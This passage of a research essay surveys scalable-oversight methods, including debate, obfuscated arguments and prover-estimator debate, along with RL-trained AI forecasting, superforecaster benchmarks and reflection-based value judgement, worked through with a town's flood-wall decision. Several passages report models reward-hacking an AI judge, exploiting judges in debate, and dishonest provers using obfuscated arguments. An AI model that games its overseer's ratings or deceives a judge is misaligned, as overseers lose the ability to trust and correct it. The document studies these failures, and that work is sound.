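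An honest argument can look much like a flawed one, because a true conclusion may also need hundreds of steps that all have to hold. In both cases, one debater says the argument is very probably sound and the other says it contains an error somewhere. In the honest physics arguments, judges often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to favour the right side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

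They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if it has many flaws. They also believe that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments. An expert may know the answer from years of experience but have no short argument that a layperson could check. Barnes added in the comments that debate probably doesn't work well for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data.

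Amplification has the same weakness. According to Barnes, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. A bad decomposition may lead to a wrong answer and a good one to the right answer, and it isn't always possible to tell them apart without examining both trees in full.

Debate would be unnecessary if a person could practically check an AI's whole computation by dividing it into steps simple enough to judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a computation that is short for the AI may become far too long when divided this way. For example, if the new length is the cube of the original, 1,000 steps become a billion.

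### Making the prover name the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the honest side no longer has to find the false step. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and divides it into claims. The other, the estimator, only assigns each claim a probability of being true. The prover then has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong.

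Suppose a prover defends the wall by arguing that nobody will build behind it. It divides the land into smaller and smaller areas, down to 15,000 plots, and claims that each will still be empty in 2056. The opponent is sure that builders will put up about 1,500 homes but doesn't know where. In an ordinary debate, the opponent would have to pick one plot to dispute, and nine times in ten that plot would stay empty. An estimator can instead give every plot a 10 percent chance of a home. The prover knows no more about individual plots, so it can't identify any for which 10 percent is too high or too low.

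Each round of the debate works as follows:

1. The estimator has already given the current claim a probability. The prover says whether it is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover divides the claim into q smaller claims, and the estimator says how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. If the new probabilities imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains or loses in proportion to the difference, depending on whether it named the right direction.
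4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims for the next round. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

If the estimator first gives a claim a probability of 0.3, but its answers about the parts imply 0.8, a prover who said "too low" gains 0.5 times that round's stake, and one who said "too high" loses the same amount. The stakes rise each round, so an honest prover can recover its earlier losses once the estimator or the human judge has to give a true answer.

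The prover now gains very little from the simplest obfuscated argument. If one of five claims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator gives each a 20 percent chance of being false. The claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.2. If the prover tries again in the next round, the error falls to 0.04.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can correctly answer every question in its own decomposition and the decomposition is stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, when the true answers to the smaller questions each change with a probability of at most ε, the answer above them changes with a probability of at most ρε, even when the changes happen together. If a conclusion needs five claims to all be true, ρ is 5. If it needs the support of only a majority of studies and two-thirds of them support it, ρ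 is 4, however many studies there are.

The other part protects against dishonest provers and doesn't require stability. For any prover, some estimator limits the prover's average reward to roughly the honest reward times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, but much less than finding every hidden flaw would take. An honest prover with only an unstable argument may therefore lose even though its conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the rules provide no way to distinguish such an argument from a false one.

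An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability, which three of the authors found and fixed. The July 2026 version shows how much work the guarantee could require. Its bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims per round. That factor is about 33,000 for five claims and over a billion for ten. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is also small, at 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for d levels, or 1/16,384 with six levels and ρ = 4. The estimator has to keep a dishonest prover's extra gains below that reward, and the bound on its work grows with the square of the precision it needs, which adds a factor of at least 268 million. These are worst-case bounds, so training might take much less work in practice.

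### Tests with people and with models

Ought, a research organisation that studied decomposition with human participants, gave people even less context than these schemes would. In late 2019, its judges could read only 650 characters. By then it had more than 60 participants, who together worked over 150 hours a week, and it had recently switched from asking people to divide up whole tasks to asking them to divide up the evaluation of experts' work. Ought also tried having language models divide up problems, but they reached only 30 percent accuracy on a set of complex web questions.

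For its next experiment, Ought (2020) wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was sound. When the arguments were not broken down, participants did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. With one or two levels of breakdown, they did better than chance because they could spot implausible steps in some arguments for false claims. This modestly supports decomposition, but the arguments were short and the reviews contained the evidence, whereas the flood tree has six levels and no text that contains the answer.

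Researchers usually test debate with models on questions that have known answers but that the judge can't easily check. In one common design, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge hasn't, but the debaters can show the judge verified quotations. Debate is compared with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that is right half the time. A judge who guesses scores 50 percent with either method.

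*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first study to find that training models to win such debates made the judge more accurate. Earlier attempts to train debaters hadn't produced a significant gain.

More recent work has used code, logic and mathematics. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above some level of ability. For example, it helped when Claude Opus 4.5 judged debates between copies of Opus 4.6, and when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both judges were only somewhat weaker than the debaters and came from the same model family, so judge and debaters may have missed some of the same errors. The result is less encouraging for debates between AIs that are far more capable than their human judge.

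*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) used a substitute for training that takes less compute, in which a model produces several attempts and keeps the one that does best with the judge. Choosing from ten attempts raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percent. Where the models learned to exploit the judge, longer debates reduced the exploitation. But improving both debaters worked no better, within the margin of error, than improving only the one that proposed answers and leaving the critic unchanged. This suggests much of the benefit came simply from having a critic.

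Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate with ordinary RL on mathematics problems, using another language model as the judge. When a single model trained on the judge's ratings, the ratings kept rising, but its true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Debate training reduced this reward hacking, and accuracy rose along with the ratings. This experiment is more relevant to the flood adviser than the reading tests are, because the adviser's overseer also has to train it on ratings that may be wrong.

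The prover-estimator protocol has done less well. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou ran the first complete test of it with language models and RL, on long texts with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but report that the incentives still went wrong. A theorem about the best strategies in a game doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

### Which obstructions matter for the flood plans

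The size of the ideas is probably the smallest problem here. Anyone can understand in a minute that a wall attracts buyers and that builders follow them, and counting homes takes only simple arithmetic. An engineer's feel for the river is harder to pass on, but surveys and flood records can replace part of it. Independent errors are also easy to remove.

Obfuscated arguments are more serious, because a forecast over thirty years can rest on thousands of small claims about rainfall, prices and building, and the overseer can't check them all. Whether that matters depends on stability, meaning whether small errors in those claims would change the recommendation. The floodplain is the better plan if builders add more than 500 homes, because the two plans are equal at 2,500 homes behind the wall (0.10 × 2,500 = 250). The estimate of 1,500 added homes could be too high by almost 1,000 without changing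 the recommendation. There is much less room for error in the wall's chance of failure. With 3,500 homes behind the wall, the two plans are equal at a failure rate of about 7.1 percent, so lowering the engineers' figure from 10 to 7 percent would make the wall the better plan.

Shared errors probably do the most damage. If every copy takes the 10 percent figure from the same engineering manual, five attempts, a vote and a debate may all leave an error in it uncorrected. The debate also has to end in a judgement that a person can make reliably. This is possible in a reading test, where the judge can look at a quotation from the story, but nobody can tell by looking at a plot of land whether it will have a house on it in 2056.

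## Outcomes that arrive too late, and what forecasting results show

By 2056 anyone will be able to count the houses behind the wall, but the town has to choose its plan in 2026. Engineers can train a system to forecast much as they train one to play games. The system makes a prediction, the event happens, and the result sets the reward. In thirty years, the system can go through that cycle 360 times on questions that take a month to settle, but only once on a thirty-year question.

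Almost everything researchers know about AI forecasting therefore comes from questions that are settled within months. This evidence helps the flood adviser only if skill at short-term forecasting carries over to forecasts decades ahead, or if an earlier measurement can substitute for the distant outcome.

### How to mark a probability

Most forecasting research uses the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question, it is

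(f − x)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the example of a forecaster who puts a 90 percent chance on an event. The score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 every time.

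The Brier score rewards honesty because a forecaster gets the lowest, and therefore best, average score by reporting the true probability. If a wall has a 10 percent chance of failing, a forecast of 10 percent scores 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 on average. A forecast of 30 percent averages 0.13, and a forecast of zero averages 0.10. A system trained to lower its score therefore gains nothing by skewing its forecasts.

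For rare events, though, a good forecast scores only slightly better than a bad one. A forecaster who gives the wall a 7 percent chance of failing averages 0.0909, compared with 0.09 for the better forecaster. The difference between their forecasts can still decide the town's plan, because the better choice changes at a failure rate of about 7.1 percent. Chance affects the outcomes so much that separating the two forecasters' scores by two standard errors would take about 1,600 walls, each observed for thirty years.

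### Substitutes for a thirty-year wait

The overseer's forecast can substitute for the outcome, but only as far as the overseer can foresee it. Other substitutes rely on facts, though each has its own weakness.

Trainers can use events that are already over and hide everything published after a chosen date from the model. They can then reward a forecast about last spring's election the same afternoon. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that forecasting companies run their systems on the same past questions as often as they like, changing the instructions or the data each time. People can't practise this way because they can't forget the outcomes.

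Outcomes have to be hidden from the model's training data as well as from the material it is given when forecasting. Training text that runs up to 2025 may reveal what happened in 2024, so researchers use events from after the training data ends, which leaves them a year or two of history. For a thirty-year question that settles today, they would need a model trained only on text from before 1996. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a model without any knowledge of modern events as the dream set-up for testing long-term forecasts. Such a model would have much less text to learn from. There are also few separate trials, since only four full thirty-year periods have passed since 1900, and all the towns in one period live through the same wars and recessions.

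Decades-old forecasts are another possible source, but many are hard to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that they are often too vague to judge. Even when the wording is precise, the agency that measured the relevant quantity may have stopped measuring it.

Early indicators are quantities that trainers can measure soon and that tend to correlate with the distant outcome, such as building permits in year three. If towns with older walls ended up with 3.3 times as many new homes as they had permitted by year three, we would expect about 1,500 homes from 450 permits. But that multiplier has to come from towns where the thirty years have already passed, and builders may have worked more slowly then. If modern builders do most of their building early, the right multiplier might be 1.1, and 450 permits would mean 495 homes, just too few to make the floodplain the better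 plan. An indicator also loses its value once a policy can earn reward by changing it directly, for example by delaying permits.

Simulations can produce long-term outcomes quickly. In a simulated business, an AI can set prices, borrow money and hire staff for ten years in an afternoon, then get a reward based on its final bank balance. It gets plenty of practice with decisions that cost money now and pay off later. But the customers follow rules that a programmer wrote, and the AI will learn any mistakes in those rules. If simulated customers never leave after a price rise, it will learn to keep raising prices. This practice probably teaches general habits, like keeping some cash in reserve, better than it teaches how real buyers will respond to a flood wall.

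### Training on events that have already happened

Researchers have made the most progress with past events. In January 2026, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, described a method that needs no human marking:

1. Freeze a collection of news articles at some date, and generate a yes-or-no question about something that should settle later.
2. Have the model read only articles from before that date, reason about the question and give a probability. Repeat this four times.
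3. Have a separate model, which can read later articles, work out what happened. Discard the question if the answer is unclear.
4. Reward each forecast with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and make reasoning that scored above the group's average more likely.

They trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 such questions, which settled within days or weeks, and tested it on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting website Metaculus. Its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, while a related model with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model only improved the score to 0.239, so the gain from training didn't come only from averaging out random errors.

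In two papers from October 2026, the model searched for its own evidence. Both used questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's probability. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events. The model searched a news archive and forecast each event on several dates before it settled, so one outcome could be used to score about four forecasts. The reward was the negative Brier score, minus penalties for badly formatted answers.

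Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a smaller model to forecast the answers to 2,113 questions 7 to 90 days before they settled. They kept only questions with a market price between 10 and 90 percent. To keep live web searches from revealing the answers, they blocked prediction-market sites, removed results dated after the forecast, and had another language model check each remaining result for hints.

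| Test | Equal odds on every outcome | Model after RL | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 293 Metaculus questions | 0.250 | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Ye and colleagues, 230 events | 0.771 | 0.626 | 0.624 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Afifi and colleagues, 265 Polymarket questions | 0.250 | 0.254 | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable. Ye and colleagues include events with more than two possible outcomes and add up the squared errors for every outcome, so their scores can range from 0 to 2.

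The trained model in the last row narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5, but both did slightly worse than someone who answered 50 percent to every question. The market price scored 0.189 on the same questions. When Afifi and colleagues showed the models that price, all of them scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat it. Ye and colleagues' model also did worse than the crowd, typically giving the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the crowd gave it. These experiments show that RL on outcomes can make a model a better forecaster, sometimes better than a larger model, but they don't show it overtaking groups of people.

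Ye and colleagues also tested where their model's improvement came from by giving other models the articles it had found before and after training. Every model's Brier score was 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles found after training. When the trained and untrained versions read the same articles, the trained version's score was better by about 0.06. So RL mostly improved the model's ability to draw conclusions from evidence, which is closer to foresight than the ability to search is.

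### How luck gets in the way of learning

Levy (2025) had much less success with real outcomes in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a thesis posted online in June 2026. Levy trained small models on questions that had already been settled, and they ended up answering 50 percent to every question.

Levy studied the problem using school arithmetic questions with answers between 25 and 75. One version of the training rewarded a model for getting close to the correct answer. The other treated the answer as a probability, so a correct answer of 60 became a target of 100 six times in ten and 0 otherwise. This imitates forecasting, where even a perfect forecast of 60 percent is scored against an event that either happens or doesn't. After 512 examples, the model trained on correct answers got about 75 percent of questions right. The model trained on random outcomes averaged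 about 65 percent, slightly worse than a model rewarded only for using the right format.

Levy then trained on the current prices of 512 Polymarket questions instead of on outcomes. After training, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters matched those prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, at least when both saw only a short summary of the news. Prices were easier to learn from than outcomes because a price of 60 percent gives the same target every time. But a model trained on prices learns to imitate the crowd, so it can pick up the traders' shared mistakes, and matching their prices more closely doesn't show whether it could forecast better than they do.

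GRPO may have made matters worse by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which Ye and colleagues show can distort forecasts. Suppose a model's forecasts that a wall will fail cluster around the correct 10 percent. When a wall fails, small differences between the forecasts change their scores a lot, so the standard deviation is large and dividing by it shrinks the training update. When a wall holds, the standard deviation is small and the division enlarges the update. Under Ye and colleagues' formula, the model would move from 10 percent towards about 1 percent. That shift would ruin the flood adviser's advice, because the case against the wall depends on a rare event.

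Ye and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues left the division out. Levy kept it, and wrote in October 2026 that this weakened the thesis's results on outcomes. Keeping the division probably doesn't explain all of the failure, because it usually causes overconfidence, but the forecasts from Levy's models moved to 50 percent. The other experiments used larger models and more questions, which may have mattered more. Either way, learning from outcomes requires many of them, and very few are available for questions that take thirty years to resolve.

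### Machines against superforecasters

The strongest AI forecasters do much better than these experimental models. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI forecasters with *superforecasters*, people whose past forecasts of world events were among the most accurate. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

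Half of a system's overall score comes from "dataset questions", such as whether a share price will rise, which a program generates from regularly updated data. The other half comes from questions on forecasting sites and prediction markets, many of them about events with no close precedent. Cassi's system was among the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from these sites and markets.

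Its design resembles a simple form of amplification. The system generates smaller questions, searches for information on each, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning and produce the final probability. This is some evidence that groups of models can forecast as well as the best individual humans on short questions. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the result comes from grouping the models and how much from the models themselves, which have also improved quickly.

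"Parity" here means that the data don't show a difference. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one observed would arise by chance about 41 percent of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind entries, the figure was around 15 percent. A small real difference could easily produce the same results.

The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The superforecasters made them in 2024, and AI systems have since answered different questions. The Institute adjusts for how hard each set of questions was, but says this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

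Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had raised this objection and several others in April in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Developers now know what kinds of dataset questions to expect, but the superforecasters in 2024 did not. The superforecasters had to answer many questions under time pressure, without the teamwork that is known to help them. An AI can also copy market forecasts. When researchers gave GPT-4.5 these forecasts for 122 questions, it submitted the same forecast for 26 of them and a very close one for most of the others.

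The company has a commercial interest, and one of its main arguments is out of date. In April, it pointed out that superforecasters were well ahead of the best AI on market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059, but that lead had gone by July. The complaint about copying still matters, because a system that copies an accurate market can reach human level without being able to forecast well on its own.

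In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters worry that a system will eventually beat the human score by chance, because developers enter many systems every two weeks. If 20 systems each had an independent 5 percent chance of a lucky win, at least one would win about 64 percent of the time. Chance could explain a single surprising result, but it is a weaker explanation for July, when 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard that used only dataset questions.

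The Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026 avoids the problem of the old baseline, because people and AIs forecast the same events over the same four months. The Hindustan Times reported that AIs came first, second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, the first time an AI had won. One man in Texas built the winning program, and said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The best human forecasters don't necessarily enter, and luck matters a lot in a single contest. Still, this contest and ForecastBench together show that the best systems are at least close to the best people at forecasting over a few months, so it is hard to maintain that a system that learned from human text must forecast worse than skilled people.

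Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the paper that he thinks people are still better than AI at forecasting years ahead, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a proper test. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but those resolved so far are mostly the ones that looked least far ahead.

The closest evidence about horizon comes from Ye and colleagues, who compared training on several forecast dates per event with training on one. The extra dates improved the Brier score by 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of the answer and by 0.072 for those made more than two weeks ahead. So training can help more as the horizon grows, at least over weeks. The same method would let a flood adviser make a forecast about one town's homes every year for thirty years and compare each forecast with the final count. But the same chance events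 in that town would affect all thirty comparisons, so the adviser would learn much less from them than from forecasts for thirty towns.

### What would happen if the town built the wall

Decisions need *conditional forecasts*, which predict what will happen if something else happens first. The town, for example, needs to know how many homes will flood if it builds the wall and how many if it buys the floodplain. Scott Alexander wrote in autumn 2026 that AIs did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to were preparing a new test, and thought that current systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

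Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead the town. Suppose 100 towns are growing and 100 are not. Each growing town adds 1,500 homes on low ground whether or not it builds a flood wall, and the other towns add none. If 80 of the growing towns and 20 of the others build walls, towns with walls add 1,200 homes on average and towns without them add 300. A forecaster who expects 900 more homes in towns with walls will be right and score very well. But the walls caused none of those homes, so a town that rejected a wall to avoid the extra homes would be making a mistake.

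The town needs a *causal forecast*, which is an estimate of the difference the wall itself would make. This estimate can't be scored directly against real outcomes, because if the town builds the wall, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A system trained on past events can therefore predict very well and still give bad advice.

One remedy is to make separate forecasts for growing and stagnant towns and compare the plans within each group. Ten yes-or-no factors give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations for each plan, which is too many for a person to forecast but easy for an AI. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. Someone also has to think to include growth among the factors, and overlooking the factor that matters is the kind of mistake that makes the flood plans hard.

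In a simulated world, researchers can observe both branches of a decision. Alexander describes a project at the Forecasting Research Institute that uses Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on from the same point as many times as they like. They can then score an AI's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts against the decision's true effect. Alexander suggests that the gaps between the three kinds of forecast might be similar in the real world, though the real world is harder to predict. That seems a reasonable starting guess, but the rules of Freeciv are fixed, so the test leaves out the difficulty of discovering which rules apply.

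### What people have managed over twenty-five years

Very few long-range human forecasts have been precisely worded and later scored. Tetlock and colleagues had a small set from 1988 and 1997, when they asked people about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last outcomes were known in 2022. Some questions were about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and others were about whose borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. Tetlock and colleagues chose these slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance.

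| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which a change happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Average Brier score, experts on the subject | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score, other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in score per year of horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Experts on nuclear weapons did clearly better than the other forecasters. They also beat a rule that gave every country the average probability of change, even though that average used knowledge nobody had in 1997. Experts on border disputes had no such advantage over other forecasters, and accuracy on those questions fell about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear questions as forecasts reached further into the future. Long-range forecasting skill evidently exists in some subjects, but expertise doesn't guarantee it.

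The study is too small to support much more than that. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them nuclear experts, and 34 took part in 1997. Most spent only about an hour on the nuclear questions. All the nuclear changes involved just three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also recalculated the scores for alternative histories, and found that the experts' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

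Tetlock and colleagues also discuss people's tendency to underestimate how risk builds up over time, a mistake that machines should be able to avoid easily. A 1 percent chance each year becomes 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, over a century. The wall's 10 percent over thirty years corresponds to only 0.35 percent a year, which people may dismiss as negligible. An adviser that does this calculation correctly could improve on many people's long-range judgement, even with no extra knowledge.

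Mistakes shared by a whole group of forecasters are more troubling. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks, and it later scored 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which may mislead them when a trend speeds up. An AI trained to forecast like them could make the same mistake, and Alexander reports that the best AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress.

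### How far ahead anyone could see

Extra intelligence may not help much with planning over decades, because the distant future is too unpredictable. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that skill has diminishing returns as the horizon grows. In a chaotic system, sophisticated forecasts beat simple ones by a wide margin over short horizons, but beyond some point neither can do better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman accepted that AIs with long-term plans might exist, but thought they would have little advantage over people who had AI help with shorter tasks. They therefore expected an AI to make a much better engineer than chief executive.

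Barak and Edelman drew part of their evidence from the test scores of Swedish army recruits. Men who later ran large companies had scored lower on average than future doctors and economists, though they earned far more. Barak and Edelman took this as a sign that raw cognitive ability matters less in jobs with long horizons. But boards choose chief executives for many reasons, including confidence and connections. Differences among Swedish men are also weak evidence about a system that could read the building records of every town in the country.

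They also argued that RL gets harder as the number of steps before a reward increases. If each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, 37 percent of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about 1 in 23,000 survives 1,000. This is a serious problem for training an agent to run a company. It affects the flood plans less because the adviser, despite the long wait for a reward, makes only one recommendation and doesn't have to get thousands of actions right.

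Weather illustrates their main argument most clearly. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If meteorologists measure the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely, the errors take about ten doublings to grow back to their old size (2¹⁰ = 1,024), which extends the forecast by about twenty days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another twenty. Extending the forecast by thirty years would require measurements more precise by a factor with about 1,650 digits. If the town's choice depended on the weather on a particular day in 2056, no amount of intelligence would overcome this limit.

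But the town needs to know only how many homes it can expect to lose. Eric Jang made a similar point about Go, where the winner can be predictable even though the moves are not. Even a perfect forecaster might only be able to say that a particular wall has a 10 percent chance of failing. That forecaster's Brier score would average 0.09, only slightly better than the 0.10 of someone who always predicted that the wall would hold. Yet knowing the right probability, and how many homes will stand behind the wall, reduces the expected loss by 100 homes, or by 50,000 across 500 similar towns.

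The calculation also assumes that the forecaster has the right model of the world and lacks only precise measurements. But the engineers who counted 2,000 homes left out a cause, a mistake that better thinking could have corrected without better measurements. Many long-range errors are probably like this, so a system that considers more causes than people do might avoid some of them.

Some direct evidence suggests that skill can extend the forecasting horizon in human affairs by more than the weather calculation implies. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. They gained those 240 days without a thousandfold advantage in information. Tetlock and colleagues' nuclear experts did better than chance over much longer periods. Both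 results suggest that human affairs don't become unpredictable at a single fixed distance, though neither proves that machines can forecast further ahead.

A planner can also correct a bad forecast when new observations come in, as in the simulated sea-wall strategy for Manhattan. Good long-term results therefore depend less on good long-term predictions. This supports part of Barak and Edelman's case, because people with short-range AI tools can make such corrections too. But the correction comes too late if the first decision is hard to undo, as it would be once 1,500 families had moved in.

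A reader commented on the essay that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that people would miss, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. This is a fair criticism of their strongest wording, though they call their claims likely rather than proven. Their argument works best against plans that need a long series of events to go right. If a plan depends on ten independent events that each have a 50% chance, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, and a cleverer planner can't change those odds just by predicting them correctly. Choosing the floodplain depends on buyers trusting walls rather than on a long series of events, and towns with older walls can already provide evidence about that trust.

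## Judging which consequences are good, and keeping the human's aims

Even if the flood adviser gets every forecast right, the town still has to decide whether sparing 100 homes is worth moving thirty farming families off their land. If moving one family is worse than flooding about 3.3 homes (100 ÷ 30), the wall is the better plan. Counting flooded homes later won't show whether moving a family is that bad.

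We therefore can't show that a machine judges consequences better in the way AlphaGo's wins showed that it played better, so "better" needs another definition. Even a system that understands exactly what the town wants may have learned to pursue something else.

### Longer thought as the standard

One option is to compare the answer people give now with the answer they would give after thinking for longer. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) examines a philosophical version of this idea. Richard Brandt proposed that "good" should mean that a person would desire the thing after what he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, the person repeatedly and vividly pictures every fact that could change a particular desire, drawing on the accepted science of the day, other facts that public evidence supports, and logic. A council member, for example, would picture a family living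 upstairs all winter with mud in the kitchen, and a farmer selling the herd.

This standard leaves room for a machine to exceed people. Suppose a council says at tonight's meeting that moving one family is as bad as flooding five homes, but would lower that to two homes after a month with the evidence. A machine adviser that gives the figure as two tonight has judged better than the council, by the council's own standard. Trainers could check this by asking a few councils to spend the month with the evidence. The value judgement becomes a forecast about people over one month instead of thirty years. But two councils could still want different things after picturing all the same facts.

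Christiano relies on much the same standard. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he agreed with Yudkowsky that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people, even with only a short time each, to eventually reach good enough answers to the questions they face.

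Christiano's essay on approval-directed agents for Arbital connects this to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means describing what is good by describing how to find out. An overseer that judged whole outcomes this way would need to be able to evaluate the entire future of the universe. Christiano thought that was overkill for the systems people would build soon. If the overseer rates single actions instead, people don't have to settle a question of value until it comes up in a particular case, and they can correct earlier answers.

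Yudkowsky doubted that a reasoner can improve indefinitely by its own standard. He imagined a neural network that plays slightly better Go the longer it runs, up to a point. Engineers train a second network to start where the first would be after 100 steps, run it for 200 more, and repeat. Without the results of finished games, the network can learn only from its own evaluations, and its play settles wherever those lead. He argued that amplification therefore works only if the original reasoner could become very smart given enough time. This objection is stronger for values than for Go, because engineers could always add the results of games but have no correct answers to add for questions of value, such as the price of a farm.

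### How thinking can change the thinker

Christiano acknowledged that thinking for a very long time might change a person's priorities, which was one reason he wanted to strengthen overseers gradually, in small and more predictable steps. His account makes the large assumption that the overseer's values stay the same while the overseer keeps changing.

Readers challenged it in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a July 2026 essay by Wei Dai, who had also questioned what HCH could do. One reader argued that the result of reflection depends on its path, because everything people learn affects how they interpret what they learn next. Slight variants of the same process could therefore end in fierce disagreement. One flood council might read the farmers' letters first and hear from flooded families a week later, while another did the reverse. Both would have all the evidence, but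 one might say four homes per family and the other two, on opposite sides of 3.3.

The same reader compared reflection to finding the prime factors of a very long number. A person finds 2 and 7 quickly, then computes for a hundred years without finding another. A stranger suggests a factor, which proves correct. The stranger then hypnotises the person into believing that the number is 2 × 2. Both interventions change the person's answer, but a method of reflection has to allow changes like the correct suggestion and prevent changes like the hypnosis.

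A second reader replied that factoring has a correct answer whatever method anyone uses, but if a person's true values are whatever their preferred way of reflecting produces, there is no separate correct answer for that process to miss. This seems right, but the town can't use it to decide which process to prefer, and the second reader admitted not knowing which one they would choose for themselves.

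### Copying philosophical reasoning

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai asks what people are doing when they reason about such questions. He suggests that people turn to philosophy when a question confuses them and they have no established method for answering it. A proof can end a dispute in mathematics, but perhaps no fixed number of arguments and replies can end one in philosophy.

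Dai compares philosophy to a computer that can revise its answer after printing it and never signals that it has finished. It solves a problem if it eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody watching can tell whether the current answer is final. Suppose a council says five homes per family after a day, two after a week and four after a month. Its choice has changed from the wall to the floodplain and back to the wall, and those answers predict poorly what it would say after a year.

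Dai uses a simplified account of how a philosopher works to explain why it is hard to train a model to continue this process. The philosopher thinks of new arguments, evaluates existing ones, and is changed by them in ways that affect both activities later. A model might learn to evaluate arguments fairly well from examples, and engineers could then search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai thought this might work, but he saw no way to be confident that leaving out the other two parts was safe. Examples of new ideas are scarce, and the training data doesn't record how the philosopher's mind changes. A model trained on this data could therefore agree with people on every question they have discussed so far and still eventually reach different conclusions from theirs.

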